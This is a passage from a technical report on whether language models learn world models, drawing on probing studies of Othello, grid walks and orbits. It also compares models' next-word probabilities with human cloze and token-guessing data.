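where $H(c)$ and $D(c)$ are the entropy and the KL divergence in that context. If a context never occurs, $f(c)$ is zero and the model's prediction there has no effect on the loss. If a context comes up once in a billion tokens and the model wastes 20 bits on it, the average loss rises by only 0.00000002 bits per token. Held-out text from the same source has the same weights, so it misses the same errors, just as a test limited to courts of nine justices cannot distinguish the handshake formula from the table. What a model does in the missing contexts depends on its inductive bias.

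*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested transformers with 86 million parameters that had learned chess from records of games. Starting from 1,000 openings in the training data, programs played against each model and chose moves meant to lead it into an illegal reply. For most models, at least one of these programs succeeded nearly every time.

### Does prediction lead to the world?

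The main argument for expecting a world model is that good prediction often requires knowing what produced the text. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a case where the correct probabilities can be calculated exactly. Each text lists a walker's moves on a square grid (left, right, up or down). In the simplest version, the walker takes 20 steps and ends where it started, and all such routes are equally likely. Suppose the walker is two squares to the right of the start after six steps. The next move is then left with a probability of 0.33, right with 0.18, and up or down with about 0.24 each. These probabilities are the same for all 225 sequences of six moves that lead to this square. A model could learn them separately for each sequence, but it would need less data and fewer parameters to keep track of the walker's position and the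 number of steps taken, and apply one rule to all 225.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020, in *Climbing towards NLU*, that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains only the words, so they argue that a system cannot learn the relation from it. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the replies, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller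 expect the octopus to fail here because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

One reply is that the octopus could have given useful advice about the bear if the islanders had spent years discussing bears. A language model's training text contains a great deal about bears, and today's chatbots do answer requests for such advice sensibly. This weakens the story as a prediction but not the argument behind it, because Bender and Koller could say that the islander supplies the meaning of a reply that the octopus assembled from patterns.

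Another reply is that text contains more than sequences of words, because people choose what to write partly according to what is true. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* proves that, if writers avoid redundancy, which sentences follow from which can be worked out from an ideal model's probabilities. Bender and Koller make a related concession about computer code, which often comes with tests that list inputs with the correct outputs. They accept that a learner able to interpret these tests could learn something about what the code means, but they count the tests as partial grounding in addition to the form.

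The two sides may disagree less about what models can learn than about what to call it. If arbitrary symbols replaced the four moves in the grid texts, a model could still learn that the symbols form two pairs, that the symbols in each pair cancel each other, and that the order of moves does not matter. It would then have learned the layout of the grid, but the text would not indicate whether the squares were streets or tiles. A world model in this report's sense needs only the layout and the rules, and experiments can test for those. Whether learning them counts as learning what the words mean depends on the definition of meaning.

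### Reading the state from the activations

One way to test for a world model is to examine the network's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Researchers run the network on texts for which they know the state of the world, then train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict that state from the activations. The language model's own parameters stay fixed. If a simple probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain the state in an accessible form.

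*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced the classic example, Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that lie between the new disc and another of the same colour. The researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves, one token per move, without giving it the rules or the board. A probe could recover which colour was on each square from the model's activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board. This second step matters because information that a probe can find may play no part in the model's predictions.

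A probe can also fail because the researcher described the state in the wrong terms. The original team needed a nonlinear probe to tell black discs from white ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that a linear probe was enough if the labels recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

A high score can mislead too. Anyone can tell from the list of moves which squares are occupied, so a probe that recovered only this would reveal nothing about the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the whole input. The scores are values of $R^2$, the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, and the normalised score is

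$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies and probed them for a quantity needed to weight the studies correctly. When the test data differed from the training data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the quantity, not because the representation had broken down. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the normalised score, which measures where the probe falls between them, went from 0.78 to 0.82. Garg also re-examined four well-known studies, including the one on Othello. Some of their claims held up against a floor calculated from the input text, but for others most of the score came from the text itself.

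In the grid-walker study, small transformers with one or two layers reached the lowest possible loss, and probes found a map of the grid just after the first attention step. The activations there contained the walker's position divided by the number of moves so far, and a measure of that number. The attention step weighted all earlier moves nearly equally. Left and right moves contributed opposite vectors, as did up and down, so opposite moves cancelled in the average. For the moves right, right, up, down, right and left, the average is a third of a square to the right per move, which over six moves puts the walker two squares to the right.

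The researchers also ran the probe in reverse, predicting the activations from the position and the time. Position and time accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations, so the map makes up most of what the network represents at that stage. The map was much the same in networks trained on walks with two possible endpoints or with obstacles. The network converted it into the probabilities for each kind of walk only at a later stage. The map also contained details that the next move did not depend on. The obstacles were placed so that three squares allowed the same moves with the same probabilities, but the map represented them separately.

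The same study also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted equally well. Probes could recover the walker's position from these too, but it was mixed with other information, and no separate map stage appeared. This is Breiman's Rashomon effect inside the network, because the training objective determines the best predictions but not how a network arrives at them. If a researcher finds no clean map, the network may still be tracking the walker in some other form. The study did not test either kind of network on walks unlike those in training, so it doesn't show whether a clean map helps on such walks.

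A transformer may keep details that are not needed to predict the next token, because they can help with later predictions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared an ordinary Othello model with a "myopic" one, which was trained without rewarding computations at one position for improving predictions at later positions. Probes recovered much less of the board from the myopic model. That model also trained less stably and predicted worse, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

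### Adapting the model to a new task

Even if a model's activations contain the state, the model may not rely on it when learning something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an inductive bias probe, which, unlike the probes above, retrains the language model itself. The researchers randomly assign an output of 0 or 1 to each state of a known world, fine-tune the model on a small set of examples, and record what it predicts for other inputs. They repeat this with 100 data sets. In the world with four directions, starting from state 0, two left turns and two right turns both lead to state 2. If the examples give an output of 1 for two left turns, a learner that relies on the state will also predict 1 for two right turns.

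Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that input $x$ leads to, and $m_D(x)$ the model's prediction after fine-tuning on data set $D$. The two measures are

$$\text{R-IB}=P\big[m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big[m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big].$$

R-IB measures how consistently the model gives the same prediction for inputs that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures how well it distinguishes inputs that lead to different states. Both are needed because a model that always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB but does not distinguish any states. Since the outputs are random, even a perfect learner would give two different states the same output half the time. The published scores are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

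The table shows results for Othello. The untrained models start from random parameters and receive only the fine-tuning. The task in the last column is to identify which colour has more discs on the board.

| Model | Top move is legal | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on which colour leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | – | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Transformer, trained on games | 99.9% | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |
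| Recurrent network, untrained | – | 0.228 | 0.990 | 75.5% |
| Recurrent network, trained on games | 99.2% | 0.632 | 0.797 | 79.2% |

Training on millions of games taught the transformer to make legal moves almost always, but it left R-IB unchanged and lowered D-IB. It also made the transformer much more accurate about which colour leads, which depends entirely on the board. The transformer must therefore have learned something about the board that the two measures don't detect.

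Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason for the low D-IB. Their models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.458 on such pairs and 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The loss would lead us to expect this, because predicting the immediate next move doesn't require telling such boards apart.

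Their best-known experiment uses planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the positions at regular intervals, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that it could serve as a token. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, even in systems it had not seen. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which by Newton's law is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$ for two masses at a distance $r$. They ran a program that searches for simple formulas on the model's predictions, and it found a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force is proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When the researchers replaced the transformer with a simple method that had access to the true state, the same program recovered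 Newton's law from all five samples.

Kepler predicted orbits without forces, using ellipses, decades before Newton explained why planets follow them. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the form of the data had made the force especially hard to find. The bins start out with unrelated vectors, so the model has to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token's vector had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, which is poor for calculating distances. Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to the training contexts, so that the models would learn to predict well despite their own small errors. They then varied how many past positions a model could use.

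With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the parameters of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With two positions, the result was reversed: about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Newton's laws explain why two positions can be enough. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1}\approx 2\,\mathbf{r}_t-\mathbf{r}_{t-1}+\mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

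where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. The equation is also a reason for caution about the result. An accurate prediction and the two input positions nearly determine the acceleration by addition and subtraction alone, so a linear probe might find the force in any network that predicts well from two positions. A floor of the kind Garg proposes would show how much of the 0.999 is due to this.

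The models with longer contexts made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose the model with the lowest error would therefore have picked a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu points out that people also predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations.

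Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning a model to test it can overwrite what it has already learned. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the deeper layers discard quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. Linear probes on the unchanged model recovered the inverse-square relation, with a correlation above 0.90 on systems outside the training range. Methods that retrained the model could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. Fine-tuning can also make a model appear to have learned more than it had. In a simulated supernova, where the original models predicted badly, a fine-tuned model still predicted the energy of the gas accurately, which it must have learned to do during the test.

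These replies undermine the claim that the orbit model contained no physics. They do not show that the model would use this physics in a new task with few examples, which is what Vafa and colleagues set out to measure. This matters in practice because people often adapt models to new tasks by fine-tuning them.

### Asking for facts that follow from the training data

Detkov and Thomson ask the model for facts that its training data omits but implies, like the missing right turn in the world with four directions. They don't probe the activations or retrain the model for the test. Their main worlds have 1,024 states. In one of them, moving left leads from each state to a randomly chosen one, and moving right always undoes this. The models train on 95% of the facts, and the remaining 5% all follow from those and the rule.

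The experiment compares two ways of presenting the same paths. Suppose an object in the small world starts at 2 and turns left twice, passing through 1 and ending at 0. In next-state training, the input is "2, left, 1, left" and the model has to predict 0. In compositional training, the input is "2, left, left", which omits the intermediate state, and the model still has to predict 0.

With next-state training, transformers learned all the training facts but got only about 0.4% of the missing ones right, no better than guessing. A larger network, a larger world and longer training made no difference. Hiding the intermediate states raised this accuracy to at least 93%. Several architectures reached an average of 96% across three kinds of rule: one action undoes another, the order of two actions does not matter, and one action equals two others in a row. None learned that repeating an action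 three, four or five times leads back to the start, even when the training paths were long enough to include the whole loop.

Detkov and Thomson think that the intermediate states allow a model to solve each step separately. It can look up where left leads from 2 and from 1 without relating one action to another. Without the intermediate states, the model has to combine the actions internally, so a rule that relates them becomes useful. Learning the rule took much longer than learning the facts. The transformers got all the training facts right after 1,200 training steps but needed about 16,000 to get half of the missing ones right. An engineer who stopped training once the training facts were correct would have concluded that the model could not generalise.

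Some missing facts depend on other missing facts. Suppose that in a world where the order of actions does not matter, forward leads from 1 to 0, right leads from 0 to 2, and right leads from 1 to 3. Going forward and then right from 1 leads to 2, so going right and then forward must also lead to 2, which means that forward leads from 3 to 2. If one of the three premises is also missing from the training data, the model has to infer it first. Transformers trained on hidden paths of two actions got 95% right when one round of inference was enough, 49% when two were necessary, 15% with three and 5% with four. Training on paths of four actions raised accuracy for two rounds to 95%.

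The difference between the two kinds of training may explain some of the disagreement among the earlier experiments. Othello games and grid walks list only the moves, so a predictor has to track the state itself, as in compositional training, while the orbit data give the planets' positions at every step. But this cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Vafa and colleagues' Othello models were also trained only on moves and still scored poorly on the inductive bias probe.

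### From small worlds to large language models

Most of these networks were tiny and learned from a single kind of data, while a large language model learns from text on nearly everything. Detkov and Thomson therefore repeated their experiment with pretrained models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They took 512 people and their relationships from Wikidata, renamed the people, and fine-tuned the models on sentences about them. A sentence might read "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" in next-state phrasing, or "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" in compositional phrasing.

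With next-state phrasing, the models got about 1% of the missing facts right. Compositional phrasing raised this to 45% for relations that undo each other, such as predecessor and successor, and to 73% for grandparents. The 73% is partly due to a shortcut, because the sentence about Dana's parent's parent nearly states that Vera is her grandparent. When the researchers removed such sentences from a comparable artificial world, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. Neither phrasing taught the models to infer "Ines's child is Dana" from "Dana's parent is Ines", probably because a parent can have several children. In artificial family trees where everyone had exactly one child, a compositionally trained transformer got 99% of the missing facts right, but a 10% chance of a second child reduced this to 63%.

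So the pattern from the small worlds also appears in pretrained models, at least for new facts that they learn by fine-tuning. Large models may not be this bad at family relationships in general, because the models here had to recall the facts from their parameters. A chatbot with "Dana's parent is Ines" in its prompt only has to work out the reverse relation. Ordinary text also states many facts in both directions and with varying amounts of detail. One match report gives the score after every goal, while another skips from the first goal to the final result, so pretraining probably mixes both kinds of training.

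Other tests suggest that large models can fail to apply a rule they can state. Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a list of 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun. Ten positions came with a number, and the models had to supply the rest. The prompt did not say that the numbers were gravitational forces. In the published example, the number at (−26.06, −7.01) is $2.908\times10^{-5}$. Multiplying it by the squared distance from the sun, 728.3, gives 0.0212. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other position gives the force there, such as $3.23\times10^{-5}$ at (−20.28, −15.66). All three models could state Newton's law if asked, but most of their estimates were poor. The test was small, with five solar systems per model, and these models are now several generations old.

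*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found a similar weakness in play. In positions unlike those of ordinary games, the models' moves without extended reasoning became no better than random, and the share of illegal moves rose sharply. The rise in illegal moves is more telling because the rules are the same in every position. The study dates from January, before the release of the strongest current systems, and it describes trends across generations of models but does not claim that they are laws.

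All of these tests require a researcher to specify the states and rules in advance. Researchers can do this for chess, orbits and family trees, but not for the whole world that ordinary text describes, and the people who write that text also disagree and make mistakes. So researchers have to test a large language model one small domain at a time.

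## Comparing a model's next-word guesses with people's

Testing whether a model matches people is easier than testing whether it matches the world, because researchers can give a model and people the same unfinished sentence and compare their answers. But they first have to choose which of at least three human distributions the model should match.

The writer of a sentence that begins *After a cup of* usually knows which drink comes next, so the writer's own distribution puts nearly all the probability on one word. A reader who has seen only the opening has to guess, and might think *tea* twice as likely as *coffee*. If many readers give one guess each, the shares of their answers form a third distribution. In *Cloze but no cigar*, Smith and Levy (2011) gave this opening to 134 students, and 61% continued with *tea* and 28% with *coffee*.

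Experiments usually record only one answer per person, which makes it hard to separate one reader's uncertainty from differences between readers. If half of a group says *tea* and half says *coffee*, everyone may have been undecided, or half of them may never have thought of coffee. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024) note in *Large-scale cloze evaluation* that researchers tend to assume, without saying so, that all participants share one distribution and that each answer is a random draw from it.

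### Why the best predictor fits no single writer

Suppose that 30% of the writers who could have produced a certain context are British and always write *colour*, while the other 70% are American and always write *color*. If a model gives *colour* the probability $q$, its average loss is

$$-0.3\log_2 q-0.7\log_2(1-q).$$

The average loss is lowest at $q=0.3$, where it is 0.88 bits. A model that imitated the American majority and gave *color* a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 2.0 bits, because its loss on each British writer would be 6.6 bits. Training therefore pushes $q$ towards 0.3, although nobody in the example chooses between the two spellings at random.

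With any number of possible writers $k$, the best prediction is an average of their distributions,

$$p(w\mid c)=\sum_k P(k\mid c)\,p(w\mid c,k),\qquad P(k\mid c)\propto P(k)\,p(c\mid k).$$

A group's weight depends on how common its writers are and how likely they would have been to write the context $c$, so an earlier *favour* raises the weight of the British writers. If neither group ever mixed spellings, that weight would rise from 0.3 to 1, and so would the probability of *colour*. If British writers used the British form 95% of the time and Americans 2%, the weight would rise to 0.95. The hidden context that Kong and colleagues assume for each document works the same way, with a topic or setting in place of a nationality.

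One artificial kind of text is constructed so that this average is the ideal predictor. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on sequences that each came from a newly drawn random program. Remembering earlier programs was useless, so the model could predict well only by working out from the context what kind of source had produced it. They then fixed the parameters and ran the model on Wikipedia in six languages, though its training data had contained no human language. Its loss fell from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes of context. A transformer can evidently learn to infer a source from a sample of its output, which the spelling example requires on a smaller scale.

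In *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023) tested the spelling example on T5, a Google model with about 770 million parameters that learned to fill gaps in text. They gave it sentences such as "My preferred words are flavour, …, and tree" and compared the probabilities it assigned to the British and American spellings of the missing word. The table shows the probability of the British spelling next to its share in T5's training text.

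| Earlier word | Distance | T5 | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | adjacent | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| American spelling | adjacent | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| British spelling | ten neutral words between | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| American spelling | ten neutral words between | 0.17 | 0.07 |

When the two words were next to each other, T5's predictions closely matched the text, including the text's inconsistency. When ten words separated them, T5 made too little use of the cue. It also failed to extend the pattern reliably to invented words with British or American endings, so it had learned more about particular words than about British and American writers.

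About three quarters of the word pairs in that training text were American throughout and only 15% were British throughout, so even an ideal predictor would favour American spellings when it had no other evidence. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) finds that current models also favour them, and that asking for British English reduces this preference but doesn't always remove it. An explicit request should determine the spelling almost completely, so any preference for American spellings that remains after one is harder to explain as accurate prediction.

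### People against models at guessing tokens

The average over writers is a probability distribution over the next token in a text, and people can try to predict that token too. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people play an online game with random passages from a collection of web pages. The players came from the researchers' laboratory and a Facebook group and earned $30 an hour. They guessed the most likely next token, saw the correct one, and then guessed the one after it.

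Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection. Even a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, did better than every player. Practice made little difference, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Tokens are an awkward unit for people, who don't normally guess whether a name will continue with *ber* or *bert*. The researchers left out line breaks and other tokens that players could not enter, which made up 6.3% of the questions. When they also restricted the comparison to tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between players and models became much smaller. They could not tell whether splitting words into tokens had been the players' main difficulty, because the restriction also removed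 many rare names, where a model's wide knowledge may help it most. They cite a study by Goldstein and colleagues that used a podcast transcript and found that 50 people together were right 28% of the time and GPT-2 36%. That gap is also much smaller, though GPT-2 is a weaker model than GPT-3.

Accuracy counts only the top guess, while a language model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the right token. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated people's perplexity from comparisons between two tokens at a time. If $h(x\mid c)$ is a reader's probability for token $x$ in context $c$, the probability for the right token $y$ follows from the ratios alone:

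$$h(y\mid c)=\left(\sum_x\frac{h(x\mid c)}{h(y\mid c)}\right)^{-1}.$$

For example, suppose a reader thinks that *the cat sat on the* continues with *mat*, *sofa* or *moon* with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the right word is *sofa*. Dividing each probability by that of *sofa* gives ratios of 2, 1 and ⅓. They add up to 3.33, and the inverse of that is 0.3, the probability the reader gave *sofa*.

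A full vocabulary would still require 50,000 ratios for each context. The researchers therefore used a small version of GPT-2 to draw about ten rival tokens, and divided each ratio by the probability GPT-2 gave the rival. This correction keeps likely tokens from counting too heavily because GPT-2 draws them more often. Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons on 120 passages, choosing one of eleven answers between 1% and 99%.

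The design gave players a reason to answer strategically. A player who thought GPT-2's tokens looked exactly like real ones would have to answer 50% every time, whatever they believed about the sentence. The researchers removed this incentive by weighting the rewards with GPT-2's probabilities, so that a player did best by reporting the ratio of their own probabilities. This method assumes that players understood the rule and played optimally, which the researchers call questionable. They also had to assume that everyone shares one distribution, since each person answered only some of the questions.

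By this estimate too, people were worse than small GPT-2 models. The estimate of their loss could be too low or too high. Drawing only a few rivals tends to make it too low. In tests on models, the error was up to half a bit with about 40 rivals per context. It grows with fewer rivals, so it may have been larger for the players, who saw only about ten. But some players found the scoring hard to understand, and someone who thought one token 10,000 times as likely as another could answer only 99%, which may have made the estimate too high. The ranking is more trustworthy than any particular figure for human perplexity, because other language models were run through the same procedure with the same rounding. The strongest models have improved a great deal since then, so their lead has presumably grown.

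Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute this lead to two kinds of memory. A reader can finish *Elvis Presley was born in the city of* with *Tupelo* only if they once learned the fact and still remember it. Children in English-speaking families have met at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3's training text was more than 100,000 times as long. A transformer also has access to every earlier word in its context. When a passage repeats itself, a well-trained model may give the repeated words probabilities near one, while readers have forgotten much of the wording.

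People predicted worse than GPT-2 in the token game, even though they wrote far better than it did. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs to find only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the continuations that other writers might have chosen, including clumsy ones.

### How the cloze procedure works

The token game scores each guess against what one writer wrote. The cloze procedure, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, has no right answers. Researchers ask people to continue an unfinished sentence and calculate the share who give each word, called the word's cloze probability. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) analyses one set of materials in which about 91% of people supplied *glasses* after openings like *Her vision is terrible and she has to wear*, about 20% after openings like *She looks very different when she has to wear*, and 1%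 after openings like *Her mother was adamant that she has to wear*.

Cloze data are coarse. If 1% of people would guess a word, there is a 67% chance that none of 40 people will mention it, and its measured probability will then be zero. This lack of resolution is one of Nair and Oh's three hypotheses for why model probabilities predict reading times better than cloze probabilities.

To compare whole distributions, researchers often use the total variation distance,

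$$\text{TVD}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_w|p(w)-q(w)|.$$

If people's shares for three words are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a model's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Half their sum is the distance between the two distributions. Here it is 0.3, so 30% of the model's probability would have to move to other words to match the human shares. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no words in common. A rank correlation, however, compares only the order of the words, and it is −0.5 here because the model gives the lowest probability to the word people chose most often.

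A distance of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two groups of people would be. Suppose a context has 100 equally likely continuations. If two groups of 20 people drew from these at random, the average distance between the groups would be about 0.83, because few of their answers would overlap. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities would be far from the human answers. Researchers therefore split the human answers into two groups, measure the distance between them, and compare the model's distance with that.

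### How far apart the answers are

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, made this comparison with the Provo Corpus, a set of 55 short passages from news, fiction and science. About 40 people had guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in the passages. The researchers generated whole words from each model and counted them the same way as the human answers. The average distance between the answers of two groups of people was 0.42. The distance from the human answers was 0.64 for GPT-2 and 0.61 for BLOOM, which has more than 1,000 times as many parameters. To show how large GPT-2's gap was in practice, the researchers replaced some of its distributions with human ones. They had to replace about 60% before the distances looked like those between people.

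GPT-2's guesses were closest to people's where the context left little choice, for instance where a verb needed a particular preposition, and furthest from them where many words would fit. Comparing words by grammatical category or general meaning gave a similar pattern, so the model and people differed in more than their choice of synonyms.

The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT was further from people's guesses than either base model. The distance was 0.76 when the researchers asked it 40 separate times and 0.82 when they asked once for a list of 40 words. Training on preferred answers could easily have this effect, since it rewards good answers, not a spread of answers that matches people's. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) measured the average uncertainty per word on human text before and after such training. It fell from 1.86 to 1.17 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but only from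 1.85 to 1.73 for Llama 3.1. Post-training seems to narrow the distribution by an amount that depends on how it is done.

Ilia and Aziz also used a common calibration test, which checks whether the words a model predicts with a probability of, say, 60% are right 60% of the time. Against the words in the original passages, GPT-2's probabilities had an average error of 0.02, while the shares of people who guessed each word had an error of 0.14. They conclude that the test is unreliable when people disagree, and it clearly doesn't measure agreement with people. But the result makes sense if the test measures how well these numbers predict how often the top word appears in the text, since GPT-2's probabilities did this well and the human shares did it less well.

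*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) uses a larger cloze dataset of 3,085 sentence openings written by psychologists, with at least 100 answers to each. It tests the Pythia family, base models that differ in size but share their training data. For *He hated bees and feared encountering a*, people's most frequent answers were *hive*, *swarm*, *bee*, *nest* and *wasp*. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's top five tokens were *swarm*, *bee*, *h*, *was* and *colony*, where *h* and *was* may be the beginnings of *hive* and *wasp*.

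Over all the openings, the rank correlation between that model's probabilities and the share of people who gave each word was about 0.49. The model assigned an average probability of only about 0.25 to words that three quarters of the people gave. Agreement was better for words that hardly anyone gave and words that everyone gave. The comparison favored the model because it counted only the first token of each human answer, and the probability of a token such as *h* includes every continuation that starts with it.

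Several things could lower the figure of 0.25 without the model being bad at predicting text. The sentences were meant to end with the missing word, so people may have passed over adjectives that could come before it, while a model has to leave some probability for phrases like *a large swarm*. Jacobs and Grobol partly checked this by rescaling the probabilities so that only the words people had given counted. The model still tended to give people's answers too little probability, but the shortfall was now mainly in the less common answers, and it may have given the most popular ones slightly too much. So part of the original gap for popular words probably came from probability that the model had put on words nobody gave. Selecting words that a very high share of people gave also tends to pick cases where people agree more than any other measure would suggest, so some shortfall is to be expected.

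Within the Pythia family, larger models agreed better with people, up to the largest one tested. Longer training brought diminishing returns, and agreement declined somewhat towards the end. Jacobs and Grobol also compared the models with simple counts of five-word sequences in Wikipedia. The correlation with these counts was 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for the largest, but only 0.18 for people's answers. Larger models thus seem to get closer to people partly by relying less on which words often appear together. It is unclear whether this continues in models hundreds of times larger. The tiny gain from GPT-2 to BLOOM is a reason for doubt, although the measures and materials differ and BLOOM learned from different text.

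### People's guesses are not the statistics of text

These comparisons would be easier to interpret if people guessed each next word in the same proportion as it occurs in text. Smith and Levy tested whether they do, using 300 four-word openings common enough to count directly in a trillion words of web pages. The median opening occurred 1,906 times.

| Opening | Next word | Share on the web | Share of students |
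|---|---|---|---|
| *He played a key* | *role* | 94% | 42% |
| *After a cup of* | *coffee* | 39.6% | 28% |
| | *tea* | 39.1% | 61% |
| *In the winter and* | *spring* | 66% | 40% |
| | *summer* | 4.2% | 32% |
| *It usually takes the* | *form* | 34% | 1.5% |
| | *cake* | not found | 8.3% |

On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between a word's share of the students' answers and its share in the text was 0.52 for the web and 0.59 for a collection of books. The students' answers were more evenly spread than the text. Smith and Levy's fitted formula raises each share in the text to the power 0.79 before accounting for other influences, which turns a split of 90% to 10% into about 85% to 15%. The students also favoured familiar words and words associated with one already in the sentence. For instance, *winter* brings *fall* to mind, although people usually write *fall* before *winter*.

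Some of the difference must come from the sources, because web pages contain spam and people other than San Diego students wrote most of them. Books gave much the same result, though, so people's guesses probably depart from the statistics of text. If so, a model that matched the text perfectly would match the guesses only moderately. Jacobs and Grobol's correlation of 0.49 is not far below Smith and Levy's figures, though the sentences and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

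This cannot be the whole explanation of the mismatch. In Smith and Levy's data, people's answers are more spread out than the words that actually come next in text, while the Pythia models' guesses are more spread out than people's. If the psychologists' sentences resembled the web openings in this respect, an ideal model of text would have spread its guesses less than people do, and the Pythia models' wider spread would be an error. But psychologists often write sentences to make a particular last word obvious, and such sentences occur too rarely in ordinary text for anyone to count what follows them.

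### Training on people's guesses

Ilia and Aziz suspected that models fail to match the spread of people's answers because their training text rarely contains more than one continuation of the same context. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, tested this idea by training models on the Provo answers. For GPT-2, they replaced the single correct word in the cross-entropy loss with the share of people who gave each word, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those shares. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model with about 7 billion parameters, they made each person's answer a separate training example. They kept a fifth of the passages for testing, and the table gives the average distance from people's answers on those passages.

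| Further training | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The original passages, one continuation each | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| Only the most common human answer | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All human answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Two groups of people | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on the original passages changed almost nothing, so unfamiliar subject matter was not the problem. Training on only the most common answer produced nearly all of GPT-2's improvement, which suggests that GPT-2 mostly learned what sort of word people tend to give. The full set of answers made a clearer difference to Mistral, which ended up closer to people than GPT-2 did and closed about 85% of its original gap. GPT-2 got most of the benefit from sixteen answers per context.

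A few dozen passages can't have taught Mistral much English. More likely, the model already had the information needed to predict people's guesses but had been trained to do something else. This weakens Ilia and Aziz's explanation a little. Ordinary training can teach a spread of continuations without repeated contexts, by pooling similar ones, but that spread reflects what people write rather than what they guess. Training on people's guesses also made Mistral give the expected word less often on factual questions with a single correct answer, though GPT-2, which had been poor at them, improved somewhat.

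### Better at text, only moderately close to people

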